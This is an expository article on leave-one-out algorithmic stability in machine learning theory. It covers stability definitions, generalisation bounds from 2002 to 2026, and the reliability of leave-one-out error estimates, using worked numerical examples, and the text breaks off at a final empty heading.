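# Leave-one-out stability: how much a trained model changes when one training point is removed

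## What it means for a learning algorithm to be stable

A learning algorithm is stable if small changes in its training data have little effect on its output, a property called algorithmic stability. The change theorists have studied most is the removal of a single example. By this measure, an algorithm is stable if training on the full data set and training with one example left out give nearly the same result, no matter which example is removed. Barber and Samworth (2026), in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, list consequences of stability, including guarantees about performance on new data and the validity of cross-validation, which scores a predictor on examples held back from its training.

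A learning algorithm takes a set of examples, called the training set, and returns a predictor. Each example z is a pair (x, y), where x is an input, such as the measurements of a house, and y is the answer that goes with it, such as the price. The predictor f gives an answer f(x) for any input x, including inputs outside the training set. The theory assumes that the m training examples are drawn independently from the same distribution and that their order does not affect the predictor. A loss ℓ(f, z) measures how bad the predictor's answer is on one example. It is usually the squared difference (f(x) − y)² when y is a quantity, and often 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one when y is a category.

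The training error is the average loss over the m training examples, and the test error is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same source. Because the source is unknown, practitioners estimate the test error on held-out data. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. It is usually positive because chance features of the training sample influence both the fitted predictor and its training error (Lei, 2025, *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*). If an algorithm is stable, its predictor would have done almost as well on a training example without training on it, so its training error is similar to its error on new data.

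### A line through three points

Three training examples, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 4), make a case small enough to work by hand. The algorithm fits a line through the origin, f(x) = wx, by least squares. The best slope w is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x², which for all three points is 17/14, or about 1.21. Leaving out each point in turn gives three more slopes.

| Point left out | Slope without it | Loss at that point, trained on all three | Loss at that point, trained without it |
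|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 16/13 ≈ 1.23 | 0.046 | 0.053 |
| (2, 2) | 1.3 | 0.184 | 0.360 |
| (3, 4) | 1 | 0.128 | 1.000 |
| Average | | 0.119 | 0.471 |

The average of the third column is the training error. The fourth column gives the loss on each training point when the predictor is trained without it, and the average of that column is the leave-one-out error. Here the leave-one-out error is about four times the training error, and the loss rose on every point. In general, if an algorithm simply minimises training error, leaving out a point never lowers the loss on that point. Whether the leave-one-out error is a good estimate of test error is a separate question.

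Dropping (3, 4) moves the slope by 3/14, thirteen times as far as dropping (1, 1). In general, dropping a point moves the slope by the point's x times its residual (its vertical distance from the line fitted to all the points), divided by the sum of x² over the remaining points. The change is large when the point is far from x = 0 and far from the line, and it shrinks as more data are added. With a hundred copies of each point, so that m = 300, dropping one copy of (3, 4) moves the slope by about 0.0008 instead of 0.21.

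### Four things that can move

"The predictor barely changes" is ambiguous, because removing a point can change the weights (here the single number w), the output at some input, the loss on some example, or the test error. Dropping (3, 4) changes the weight by 0.21 and the output by 0.21 times x, which is 0.64 at x = 3 and 2.1 at x = 10. It changes the loss at (3, 4) by 0.87. The change in test error depends on the source.

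Some of these changes bound others. For a predictor that is a weighted sum of its inputs, the change in output at x is at most the length of the change in the weight vector times the length of x, so small weight changes guarantee small output changes if the inputs are bounded. If the loss is Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most a fixed constant σ times the change in the output, then a small change in output guarantees a small change in loss. For any loss, the change in test error is at most the average size of the change in loss, because test error is an average of losses. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002), which set the standard definitions, uses the steps from weights to outputs to loss to show that a broad family of algorithms is stable.

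With squared loss, the second link fails unless the outputs and answers are bounded. In the three-point example, suppose a fresh example at x = 3 has the extreme answer y = 100. Dropping (3, 4) changes the output there by only 0.64 but changes the loss by about 124, and this change in loss grows without limit as y increases.

None of these implications holds in reverse. Outputs can change without changing the loss, if the loss is flat in that region, and individual losses can change without changing the test error. For example, at x = 1.4 the line fitted to all three points predicts 1.7, and the line fitted without (3, 4) predicts 1.4. If new answers at that x are 1.4 half the time and 1.7 the other half, every loss there changes by 0.09, some up and some down, but the average is 0.045 for both lines. If the answers at every x are distributed symmetrically about the line midway between the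 two, the test error is the same for both lines, although their predictions differ everywhere except at the origin.

Kearns and Ron (1997), in *Algorithmic Stability and Sanity-Check Bounds for Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation*, describe a more realistic way for a predictor to change a lot while its test error hardly changes. Two very different predictors may have nearly equal test error. An algorithm that minimises training error may return the slightly worse one on a small sample, then switch to the other after a few more examples.

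### Support vector machines and layered predictors

Two families of predictor show how much the first link depends on the shape of the model. A support vector machine (SVM) in its basic form sorts inputs into two classes, labelled +1 and −1, by the sign of a weighted sum f(x) = w·x. Training looks for the weights that minimise

(1/m) Σ max(0, 1 − y f(x)) + λ‖w‖²

where the sum runs over the training points. The first term, the hinge loss, is zero for a point that lies on the correct side with an output of size at least 1, and grows in proportion to the shortfall otherwise. The second term penalises large weights. The number λ, the regularisation strength, sets how many training mistakes the algorithm will accept for the sake of small weights. Small weights go with a wide margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest correctly classified points. Only some training points,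 the support vectors, determine the solution: drop any other, keep the balance between the two terms as it was, and the machine is the same as before. SVMs also exist for predicting quantities. A kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two inputs, allows curved boundaries with the same mathematics, and the bound from weights to outputs survives as long as the kernel is bounded. The hinge loss is Lipschitz with σ = 1, so an SVM satisfies every link in the chain.

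In a layered predictor, such as a neural network or a stack of SVMs, the outputs of earlier units are the inputs to later ones. For example, a model with one weight in each of two layers computes f(x) = v·u·x. If u = 2 and v = 3, the output is 6x. If removing a training point increases each weight by 0.1, the output becomes 6.51x. The first layer's shift adds 0.3x because the second layer multiplies it by 3, the second layer's shift adds 0.2x, and the two shifts together add the remaining 0.01x. The effect of a change in an early layer therefore depends on the size of every later weight, and bounding the inputs x is no longer enough to limit the change in output. The weights can also change without changing the function, since u = 3 and v = 2 also give 6x.

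Kearns and Ron pointed out that gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps, often starts from random weights and can end with different weights on the same sample. They thought it far from obvious that one could say anything useful about how much the predictor itself changes when one training point is removed under backpropagation, the standard way of computing those steps in a neural network.

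### Four definitions and their order

Let f be the predictor trained on all m points and f₋ᵢ the one trained without point i. Bousquet and Elisseeff measure how much f and f₋ᵢ differ by the difference in their losses, and call the bound on this difference β. A larger β means a less stable algorithm.

- *Hypothesis stability*: for every i, the average of |ℓ(f, z) − ℓ(f₋ᵢ, z)| is at most β, where the average runs over random training sets and a fresh example z.
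- *Pointwise hypothesis stability*: the same, with the loss taken at the removed point zᵢ instead of at a fresh example.
- *Error stability*: for every training set and every i, the test errors of f and f₋ᵢ differ by at most β.
- *Uniform stability*: for every training set, every i and every example z whatsoever, |ℓ(f, z) − ℓ(f₋ᵢ, z)| is at most β.

In the three-point example, the pointwise version uses the difference between the last two columns of the table, which averages 0.35. A full calculation would also average this difference over training sets.

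Any algorithm with a bounded loss has some β, so stability depends on how fast β shrinks as m grows. Bousquet and Elisseeff call an algorithm stable only if β falls like 1/m. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), which calls uniform stability the most common definition, requires only that β go to zero. Its version also covers randomised algorithms, by averaging the loss over the algorithm's random choices before comparing f with f₋ᵢ.

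Uniform stability is the strongest of the four notions and implies the other three. Bousquet and Elisseeff rank error stability as weaker than hypothesis stability because changes in individual losses can cancel in the test error, as they do at x = 1.4. Their definitions don't quite support this ordering, because they require error stability on every training set but hypothesis stability only on average over training sets, and a bound on the average doesn't bound the worst case. If both are averaged, hypothesis stability does imply error stability. The implication also holds for the definitions of Kearns and Ron, who introduced error stability and state both notions as bounds that hold with high probability. For judging how well cross-validation estimates error, *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority* (2026) treats hypothesis stability as stronger than necessary and prefers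 the weaker notion.

An algorithm can be stable on average but very unstable in the worst case. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which the data are zeros and ones and the algorithm returns whichever is more frequent. Removing one of the m data points can flip the answer only when the counts are about equal, which happens with a probability of order 1/√m. For 100 fair coin flips, an exact tie occurs about 8 per cent of the time. The majority vote is therefore stable on average. In the worst case it is as unstable as possible, because a tied sample exists for every even m, and removing one point from it can change the loss from 0 to 1. At least on large samples, the only rules for this problem that avoid such instability always return the same answer, whatever the data.

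If a classifier's loss can only be 0 or 1, its uniform stability can only be 0 or 1, and it is 0 only if removing a training point never changes a prediction. Bousquet and Elisseeff avoid this by using the real-valued output behind the label, such as w·x in an SVM, and replacing the jump in the loss with a linear slope of width γ. A change of β in the output then changes the loss by at most β/γ.

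### Removing a point or replacing it

Many proofs, including those in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026), replace a point with a fresh one instead of removing it, which keeps the sample size at m. If removing point i changes a predictor by at most β, replacing it changes the predictor by at most 2β, because the predictors trained before and after the replacement are both within β of f₋ᵢ, the predictor trained on the other m − 1 points. In the example of the line fitted to three points, replacing (3, 4) with (3, 2) lowers the slope from 17/14 to 11/14. The slope without the third point is 1, exactly halfway between them, so replacing the point changes the slope twice as much as removing it. *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (2026) derives the same factor of two for an average-case version that measures the distance between the estimates themselves.

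Stability under replacing a point does not imply stability under removing one. Lei's counterexample is a procedure that returns the average of the m data points if m is even and the average plus 1 if m is odd. Replacing one value changes the result by an amount of order 1/m, but removing one switches m between even and odd, which changes the result by about 1. Removal stability therefore also requires the algorithm to behave similarly at neighbouring sample sizes. Reasonable algorithms do, and Lei does not regard the difference between the two kinds of stability as substantial in practice.

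The 2β argument depends on where the loss is measured. It works for fresh examples and for all examples at once. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that removal and replacement are in general incomparable if the loss is measured only at the removed point, and some of their theorems hold only for replacement.

### Nearest neighbours, where the idea began

The first results of this kind concerned rules that label an input using the k training points closest to it, for example by majority vote. Rogers and Wagner (1978), in *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules*, showed that the leave-one-out error of such a rule is close to its true error for any data distribution. Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates*, sharpened the result. Both proofs rely on the property that Kearns and Ron later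 named "hypothesis stability".

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier predicts the label of a new input from only k of the m training points. Because all the points come from the same source, each has probability k/m of being among those k. Removing a point that is not among them changes nothing, so removing one point changes the prediction with probability at most k/m, which is 0.005 for 5 neighbours and 1,000 points. For a majority vote between two classes, Devroye and Wagner improved this bound to something of order √k/m, because removing one neighbour matters only when the vote is close. With 100 neighbours and 1,000 points, that lowers the bound from 0.1 to about 0.016. These bounds hold however complicated the boundary between the classes is, which is why stability arguments work for nearest neighbours when arguments that count the available predictors do not.

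The single-nearest-neighbour rule also shows how much the four definitions can differ. Suppose the inputs vary continuously and the labels are fair coin flips, so there is nothing to learn. Each training point is its own nearest neighbour, so the training error is zero, which Devroye and Wagner observed is true whatever the test error. If a point is removed, the rule predicts its label from the nearest remaining point and is wrong half the time, so pointwise hypothesis stability is 0.5, however large m is. At a fresh input, the prediction changes only if the removed point was the nearest and the next nearest has the other label, so hypothesis stability is 1/(2m), or 0.0005 with 1,000 points. The test error is 0.5 before and after the removal, so it changes by 0. Uniform stability is 1, because in some training sets the nearest point has one label and all the others have the opposite one.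 Only the pointwise and uniform values suggest that the training error of zero is a poor estimate of the test error.

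## How stability limits the gap between training and test error

On coin-flip labels, the single-nearest-neighbour rule has a generalisation gap of 0.5 and a pointwise hypothesis stability of 0.5. These match because, averaged over training sets, the gap of any learning algorithm equals the average change in loss at a fresh point when that point replaces one of the training points. A stable algorithm therefore has a small gap on average. Bounding the gap for a single given training set is harder, and the best general bound dates from 2026.

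### The average gap is the effect of one swap

Let f be the predictor trained on all m points and z′ a fresh example from the same source. Let f′ be the predictor the algorithm returns when z′ replaces training point zᵢ. Bousquet and Elisseeff compare f and f′ at z′.

- The average test error is the average of ℓ(f, z′), because z′ played no part in training f.
- The average training error is the average of ℓ(f, zᵢ). All the points come from the same source and their order makes no difference, so every training point has the same average loss.
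- The average of ℓ(f, zᵢ) equals the average of ℓ(f′, z′). Both are the loss of a predictor at one of its own m training points, and only the names of the points differ.

Subtracting the training error from the test error gives

average gap = average of [ℓ(f, z′) − ℓ(f′, z′)]

The right-hand side compares the losses at z′ of two predictors, one trained without z′ and one trained with it. Under uniform stability β, replacing one training point changes the loss at any point by at most 2β, so the average gap is at most 2β.

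Average-case stability gives a finer version by comparing f and f′ with f₋ᵢ, the predictor trained on the m − 1 points that f and f′ share. Between f and f₋ᵢ, the expected loss on z′ changes by at most the hypothesis stability, because neither predictor was trained on z′. Between f₋ᵢ and f′, it changes by at most the pointwise hypothesis stability, because z′ is the one training point that f′ has and f₋ᵢ lacks. For the nearest-neighbour rule these terms are 1/(2m) and 0.5, so the pointwise term accounts for nearly all of the bound on the gap.

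To check the identity on a stable algorithm, suppose the data are m = 1,000 fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and the algorithm predicts their average under squared loss. Removing one flip changes the average by at most 1/m and the loss by at most 2/m, so β is at most 0.002 and the average gap is at most 0.004. Calculated directly, the average gap is 1/(2m), or 0.0005.

### From the average to one training set

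A small average gap does not rule out large gaps. An algorithm whose gap is +0.3 on half of all training sets and −0.3 on the other half has an average gap of zero. Markov's inequality shows that a small average implies a small chance of a large value, but only for quantities that cannot be negative. The gap can be negative, as Feldman and Vondrák (2018) point out in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*.

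The bounds below also depend on M, the largest value the loss can take, and on the failure probability δ, the chance that a bound does not hold for a randomly drawn training set. With squared loss and unbounded answers, the loss has no largest value, so the bounds do not apply.

Bousquet and Elisseeff first bound the average of the squared gap, which cannot be negative. If the pointwise hypothesis stability is β₂, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gap is at most

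√((M² + 12Mmβ₂) / (2mδ))

With m = 1,000, M = 1, δ = 0.05 and β₂ = 0.001, this bound is 0.36. It requires stability only on average, but it grows quickly as δ shrinks, and practitioners often need a small δ. Someone who trains with 100 different settings and keeps the one with the lowest training error needs the bound to hold for all 100 at once, which requires a δ of 0.0005 for each. The bound then rises to 3.6, which is useless because no loss exceeds 1. Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, give this kind of tuning as a reason to want bounds that depend on δ only through its logarithm.

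Theorem 12 of Bousquet and Elisseeff bounds the gap between training and test error. It requires uniform stability, and the proof bounds how much the gap can change when a fresh example replaces one training point.

Replacing one training point changes the loss at every example by at most 2β, so the test error also changes by at most 2β. In the training error, the losses at the m − 1 points that stay in the set each change by at most 2β. The loss at the replaced point can change by as much as M, but it has a weight of only 1/m. The training error therefore changes by at most 2β + M/m, and the gap by at most c = 4β + M/m.

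McDiarmid's inequality does the rest. It concerns any quantity computed from m independent inputs that moves by at most c when one input changes. The probability that such a quantity exceeds its average by t or more is at most exp(−2t²/(mc²)). Many independent inputs rarely all push in the same direction, so the quantity strays from its average by something like c√m, although changing every input could in principle move it by cm. Setting the probability equal to δ and solving for t gives t = (4mβ + M)√(ln(1/δ)/(2m)). Since the average gap is at most 2β, with probability at least 1 − δ

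test error ≤ training error + 2β + (4mβ + M) √(ln(1/δ) / (2m))

With m = 1,000, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.0387. For β = 0.001, the bound on the gap is 0.002 + 5 × 0.0387, or about 0.20, so a training error of 0.10 guarantees a test error below 0.30 on 95 per cent of training sets. Lowering δ to 0.0005 to cover all 100 settings raises the bound only to 0.31. For β = 0.05, the bound is 0.1 + 201 × 0.0387, or about 7.9, which is uninformative because the gap cannot exceed 1.

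For β = 0 the bound is 0.039, the margin of error that Hoeffding's inequality gives for an average over 1,000 held-out examples. The two match because an algorithm with β = 0 ignores its data, so its training points are as good as held-out ones for estimating test error. The terms in β account for scoring the predictor on the points it was trained on.

The part of the bound that depends on β grows with m unless β falls fast enough. Its largest term is roughly β√(8m ln(1/δ)). If β is proportional to 1/m, this term shrinks like 1/√m, the same rate as the margin of error for held-out data. If β = 1/√m, the term is 4.9 at δ = 0.05 whatever the sample size. If β stays at 0.001 while the training set grows from a thousand points to a million, the bound rises from 0.20 to 4.9. This is why Bousquet and Elisseeff require β to fall like 1/m.

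That requirement excludes important cases. Feldman and Vondrák note that for regularised training and for gradient descent on convex problems, expected test error is lowest when β is of order 1/√m, which is exactly where Theorem 12 stops being informative.

### Why the 2002 proof loses a factor of √m

The average gap is at most 2β, but Theorem 12 allows a deviation of order β√m. *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) traces the difference to a loose step in the theorem's proof. Like the other later papers, it measures stability by s, the largest change in loss at any example, over all training sets, when one training point is replaced. This s is at most 2β.

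The gap is within 2s of the average of m terms, one for each training point. To compute the term gᵢ, we replace zᵢ with a fresh example, train the algorithm, and subtract the resulting predictor's loss at zᵢ from its test error. We then average this difference over the choice of the fresh example. Because the predictor was trained without zᵢ, gᵢ averages to zero over draws of zᵢ, whatever the other points are.

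The terms are also nearly uncorrelated. The term gᵢ depends on another point zⱼ only through the training of the predictor, so replacing zⱼ changes gᵢ by at most 2s, and replacing zᵢ likewise changes gⱼ by at most 2s. Each term averages to zero over its own point, so only the product of these two changes contributes to the average of gᵢgⱼ, which is at most 4s². The mean square of the average of all the terms is therefore at most M²/m + 4s², and its root is at most M/√m + 2s, where s is not multiplied by √m.

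The 2002 argument does not use this near-independence. Bousquet and colleagues observe that the argument would give the same bound even if the parts of the gᵢ that depend on the other points were all the same random variable.

### Sharper bounds, 2018 to 2026

Feldman and Vondrák's 2018 paper proved that the mean of the squared gap is at most 16s² + 2/m when M = 1. For β = 0.05 and 1,000 points, s is at most 0.1 and the root of this bound is 0.40. This is informative because the gap can be as large as 1, whereas Theorem 12 gives a bound of 7.9. However, the 0.40 limits only the typical gap, and some training sets could have a much larger one. By Chebyshev's inequality, the gap exceeds 0.9 on at most 20 per cent of training sets. For a guarantee that fails on at most 5 per cent, the same inequality gives a bound above 1, which is uninformative.

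In its bound on rare large gaps, the same paper replaced the stability term of order s√m with one of order √s, using a technique from differential privacy (which limits what an algorithm's output reveals about any one person's data). Suppose we run the algorithm on many independent training sets and pick a run whose gap is close to the largest. If the picking rule is stable, the whole procedure is stable, so the average gap of the picked run is small. If even the largest gap among many runs is usually small, a single run seldom has a large one.

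Their 2019 paper gave a simpler proof of the √s bound and then improved it. If all but k of the training points are held fixed, the predictor depends on only k random points, and McDiarmid's inequality gives a bound of order s√k + 1/√k. Choosing k = 1/s makes this 2√s. To improve on this, the proof subtracts averages, clips extreme values and repeats the reduction on smaller and smaller sets. After about ln m rounds, the stability term is s ln m ln(m/δ). When s is of order 1/√m, the bound is within logarithmic factors of the one for an algorithm that ignores its data. The result also confirmed a conjecture of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that regularised training on convex problems achieves nearly the best possible rate with high probability, as well as on average.

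Bousquet and colleagues shortened the proof and reduced the term to s ln m ln(1/δ). They group the training points into pairs, the pairs into fours, and so on up to the whole set, and bound the contribution of each level. With 1,000 points there are ten levels, each contributing about the same amount, which is why a factor of ln m remains. They asked whether this factor could be removed.

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, removed it in August 2026. They treat all the points at once. They first prove the bound for data made of random plus and minus signs, where the central quantity turns out to be the expected number of fixed points of a random map, and that number stays below a constant however many points there are. They then extend the result to arbitrary data by pairing every training point with an independent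 copy and choosing between the two with a coin flip. In November, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, gave a different proof that also covers gradients. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

C × [s ln(1/δ) + M √(ln(1/δ)/m)]

where C is a universal constant, a number that does not depend on the algorithm, the data or m, and whose value the authors leave unspecified.

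For β = 0.05, the expression in brackets is 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35, compared with 7.9 from Theorem 12. The new bound is weaker than this comparison suggests, because 0.35 must still be multiplied by C, and the result is informative only if C is below about 2.8. The table gives the bounds for m = 1,000, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, taking s = 2β. C is unspecified and may differ between rows.

| Bound | Order of the stability term | β = 0.001 | β = 0.05 |
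|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | s√(m ln(1/δ)) | 0.20 | 7.9 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | √(s ln(1/δ)) | 1.3 | 8.1 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | s ln m ln(m/δ) | 0.19 × C | 6.9 × C |
| Bousquet and colleagues | s ln m ln(1/δ) | 0.10 × C | 2.1 × C |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, August 2026 | s ln(1/δ) | 1.2 | 45 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, November 2026 | s ln(1/δ) | 0.06 × C | 0.35 × C |

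Among the rows with explicit constants, the oldest bound is the smallest in both columns. The August 2026 paper states its constants, but they are large. Its bound is e times the sum of 33s ln(e²/δ) and M√(2 ln(e²/δ)/m). At δ = 0.05, this bound can be smaller than Theorem 12's only with at least about 33,000 training points, and it is below 1 only if β is under about 0.0011, however many points there are.

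The newer bounds scale better. With β = 1/√m and m = 100 million training points, Theorem 12 still gives 4.9, while the August bound gives 0.09.

### Why the bound cannot improve further

Both terms in the 2026 bound are necessary. The term M√(ln(1/δ)/m) is the sampling error of a predictor chosen independently of the data. The term of order s is needed because an algorithm could return a predictor whose loss is 0.5 everywhere except at its own training points, where it is 0.5 − s. Replacing a training point changes no loss by more than s, and if fresh examples never coincide with training points, the gap is exactly s. In *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, Liu and Lu (2020) proved that gaps of order s + M/√m occur with some constant probability, but left open whether gaps that occur with small probability δ must grow with ln(1/δ).

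*The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, 2026) constructs a learning algorithm that produces these large gaps. The inputs have an enormous number of random features, each +1 or −1 and none related to the answer. The algorithm adds up each feature's values over the training set and gives the feature no weight until the total passes a high threshold. The weight then increases gradually, so replacing one training point changes each weight by at most s. On rare training sets, exactly one feature goes far past its threshold. The algorithm gives it a weight of order s ln(1/δ), which lowers the loss on the training points but not on new ones. The construction combines features with several thresholds, so one learning problem produces the large gaps at every δ down to about e^(−cm), for some constant c. The November paper by Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen has a similar construction that works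 for every δ up to 1/e.

Together, the upper and lower bounds determine what uniform stability and a bounded loss can guarantee by themselves. With probability δ, the worst stable algorithm has a gap of order s ln(1/δ) + M√(ln(1/δ)/m), or of order M if that is smaller. Dewasurendra describes the learner in the construction as adversarial. Its number of features grows exponentially with m, and nobody would train it in practice. A better bound for a particular algorithm requires using another of its properties, such as the curvature of its loss or its stability on the data it receives.

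Knowing the spread of the losses can also tighten the bounds. Once s is below about M/√m, or 0.03M for 1,000 points, extra stability hardly improves the bounds because the sampling term dominates. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)*, call this a problem inherent to all high-probability bounds on the gap. The November paper reduces this problem by replacing M in the sampling term with the standard deviation of the predictor's loss on fresh examples, but adds an M ln(1/δ)/m term.

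In the example of 1,000 coin flips, the predicted average is close to 0.5, so the loss is close to 0.25 whichever way the next coin lands, and the loss's standard deviation is about 0.016. Theorem 12 bounds the gap by 0.35. The 2026 bound is 0.06 × C if the sampling term uses M and 0.01 × C if it uses the standard deviation. The actual gap is below 0.002 on 95 per cent of training sets.

### What the bounds cannot show

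Uniform stability also depends on training sets that the source almost never produces. The majority vote has β = 1 because of tied samples, so with 1,000 flips Theorem 12 bounds its gap by 157. If the coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, near-ties never occur in practice, and the actual gap is below 0.02 on 95 per cent of training sets. A large bound is therefore not evidence of a large gap. The lower bounds do not change this, because they show only that some algorithm with a given s has a large gap, and the algorithm being studied may be very different.

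A small gap does not show that a predictor is good. An algorithm that always predicts the same label, whatever the training data, has β = 0 and, with 1,000 points, a gap of at most 0.039 on 95 per cent of training sets. On a balanced two-class problem its test error is 0.5. Because the algorithm is stable, its training error will also be close to 0.5, so the failure is visible in the training error. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* makes the same point about algorithms that choose from a small set of predictors, whose training error is a reliable guide to their test error, though both may be high.

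Stability gives no useful bound for algorithms that fit their training data perfectly. Suppose an algorithm reaches zero training error on every training set, as many large neural networks nearly do. If the label of one training point changes, the prediction there has to change to match. The loss on the original example then goes from 0 to as much as M, so s is as large as it can be and β is at least M/2. Bousquet and Elisseeff warn that a uniformly stable algorithm must accept a significant number of training errors.

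A predictor that fits its training data perfectly has zero training error whatever its test error, so its training error cannot be used to estimate its test error. Bousquet and colleagues propose starting from the leave-one-out error instead, together with a weaker form of uniform stability that ignores the loss at the training points. They add that proving such stability for realistic algorithms that fit perfectly would take more work.

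## When leave-one-out error can be trusted as an estimate of test error

The leave-one-out error stays informative even when an algorithm fits its training data perfectly, because no predictor is scored on a point it was trained on. For the single-nearest-neighbour rule with 1,000 points and coin-flip labels, the leave-one-out error is the share of points whose nearest neighbour has the other label, which is usually between 0.46 and 0.54, close to the test error of 0.5. Other algorithms can have a leave-one-out error that is right on average but far off on a particular training set.

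### Right on average

Averaged over training sets of size m, the leave-one-out error equals the average test error of the predictor trained on m − 1 points. Kearns and Ron give a short proof. Point zᵢ is independent of the other m − 1 points, so it is a fresh example for the predictor f₋ᵢ trained on them, and the average of ℓ(f₋ᵢ, zᵢ) is the average test error at sample size m − 1. The leave-one-out error is the mean of these m losses, so it has the same average.

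The identity holds for any algorithm that ignores the order of its data, stable or not, but it applies only to the average over training sets. If the m tests were independent and each loss were 0 or 1, the leave-one-out error would typically be within 1/(2√m) of its average, or 0.016 for 1,000 points. The tests aren't independent, because any two of the m predictors share all but one of their m − 1 training points, so the predictors can all fail together.

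Kearns and Ron show this with the majority vote on fair coin flips, where every prediction has a test error of 1/2. Suppose a sample of 100 flips contains 50 heads and 50 tails. Removing one head leaves tails ahead by 50 to 49, so the algorithm predicts tails and gets the removed head wrong. It gets each removed tail wrong in the same way, so the leave-one-out error is 1.

The probability of a tie is about √(2/(πm)), or 8 per cent here. On every other sample of even size, dropping one flip does not change the majority, so the leave-one-out error is the minority's share of the sample. With 100 flips, this averages 0.457 on untied samples. The average over all samples is 0.92 × 0.457 + 0.08 × 1 = 0.5, which agrees with the identity. The estimate is slightly low on the 92 per cent of samples that are untied and twice the true value on the tied ones.

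### Hypothesis stability is enough

Devroye and Wagner proved that leave-one-out error is accurate for any algorithm with good hypothesis stability. In Kearns and Ron's version, removing a point changes the predicted label on a share β₂ or more of fresh inputs with probability at most β₁. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the leave-one-out error is within

√((1/(2m) + 3(β₁ + β₂)) / δ)

of the test error. Lei proves a version that is easier to apply, based on Bousquet and Elisseeff. If the loss is at most M and hypothesis stability is β, the mean squared difference between leave-one-out error and test error is at most M²/m + 6Mβ.

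The proof expands the square into the averages of the squared test error, the squared leave-one-out error, and the product of the two errors. Apart from a remainder of at most M²/m, each is an average of a product of two losses, each measured at a point outside that predictor's training set. The three kinds of product differ only in one or two of the points the predictors trained on. Swapping the names of identically distributed points turns one kind into another, up to a few removals or replacements of a single point, which contribute at most 6Mβ in total.

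For the nearest-neighbour rule with 1,000 points, β is 0.0005. The mean squared difference between leave-one-out error and test error is then at most 0.004, so the root-mean-square difference is at most 0.063. By Chebyshev's inequality, the difference is below 0.29 on 95 per cent of training sets. The bound doesn't depend on the rule's pointwise hypothesis stability of 0.5, which made the training error a poor estimate of test error.

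The argument also applies to quantities other than prediction error. Suppose we draw m words from a language and want to estimate the probability that the next word will be new. The share of unseen words in the sample is always zero. Leaving out each word in turn and checking whether it appears among the others gives the share of words that occur exactly once, which is the Good–Turing estimate. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) proves that leave-one-out works for any sufficiently stable map from samples to events. It also gives a case where the plain sample share works and leave-one-out fails.

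Both error bounds above grow like 1/√δ, while the bounds on the gap under uniform stability grow only with the logarithm of 1/δ. The majority vote shows that the difference is real. With a million flips, ties still occur in 0.08 per cent of samples, and in each of these the leave-one-out error is off by 1/2. The training error on a tied sample is 1/2, which is correct.

For an algorithm with uniform stability β, Lei proves a bound for leave-one-out error that also depends on δ only through a logarithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the leave-one-out error is within (M/m + 2β)√(m ln(2/δ)/2) of its average. For β = 0.001, M = 1, m = 1,000 points and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.13. It shrinks to zero only if β falls faster than 1/√m, while the bound on the mean square only needs β to go to zero. Lei also extends the result to unbounded losses, such as squared error with Gaussian noise, by requiring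 large losses and large changes in loss to be rare rather than impossible.

### The sanity-check bound

Hypothesis stability is hard to establish for an algorithm that minimises training error, because removing one training point may make it switch to a very different predictor with similar test error. Kearns and Ron therefore looked for a guarantee based on error stability, which measures only the change in test error. They wanted to show that leave-one-out error is not much worse than training error as an estimate of test error, and called such a result a sanity-check bound.

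Their bound depends on the size of the class of predictors, measured by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number d for which some set of d inputs can receive all 2ᵈ possible labellings from predictors in the class. Rules of the form "positive if x is above t" have dimension 1, because no such rule makes the lower of two inputs positive and the higher one negative. Straight-line boundaries in the plane have dimension 3. By a theorem of Vladimir Vapnik, with probability at least 1 − δ the training and test errors of every predictor in the class differ by less than

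2√((d(ln(2m/d) + 1) + ln(9/δ)) / m)

For d = 3, m = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.041. Kearns and Ron proved that if an algorithm minimises training error over the class, its leave-one-out error is within

(8/δ)√((d + 1)(ln(9m/d) + 2) / m)

of its test error. The proof combines three facts:

- The algorithm has error stability, because with or without the removed point its test error is close to the best in the class.
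- The leave-one-out error is at least the training error, which by Vapnik's theorem is not far below the test error. The estimate is therefore rarely much too low.
- By the identity and error stability, the estimate is nearly right on average. If it is rarely much too low, it can't often be much too high.

The last step introduces the factor of 1/δ. With the same d, m and δ as before, the sanity-check bound is 3.9, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1, and it drops below 1 only at about 1.8 million points. Kearns and Ron say they were interested in the qualitative behaviour. They also show that some dependence on d is unavoidable, because for some algorithms that minimise training error, the leave-one-out error differs from the test error by an amount of order d/m with constant probability.

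The same proof works for any algorithm with error stability and a class of limited dimension, provided its leave-one-out error is rarely far below its training error. Kearns and Ron verify this for a family of randomised Bayesian algorithms. For gradient descent, they give only a heuristic argument that removing a point should raise the loss there, because it removes the term that pulled the weights towards fitting that point. The argument is valid for a single step, and they leave training for more steps open.

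### Error stability alone

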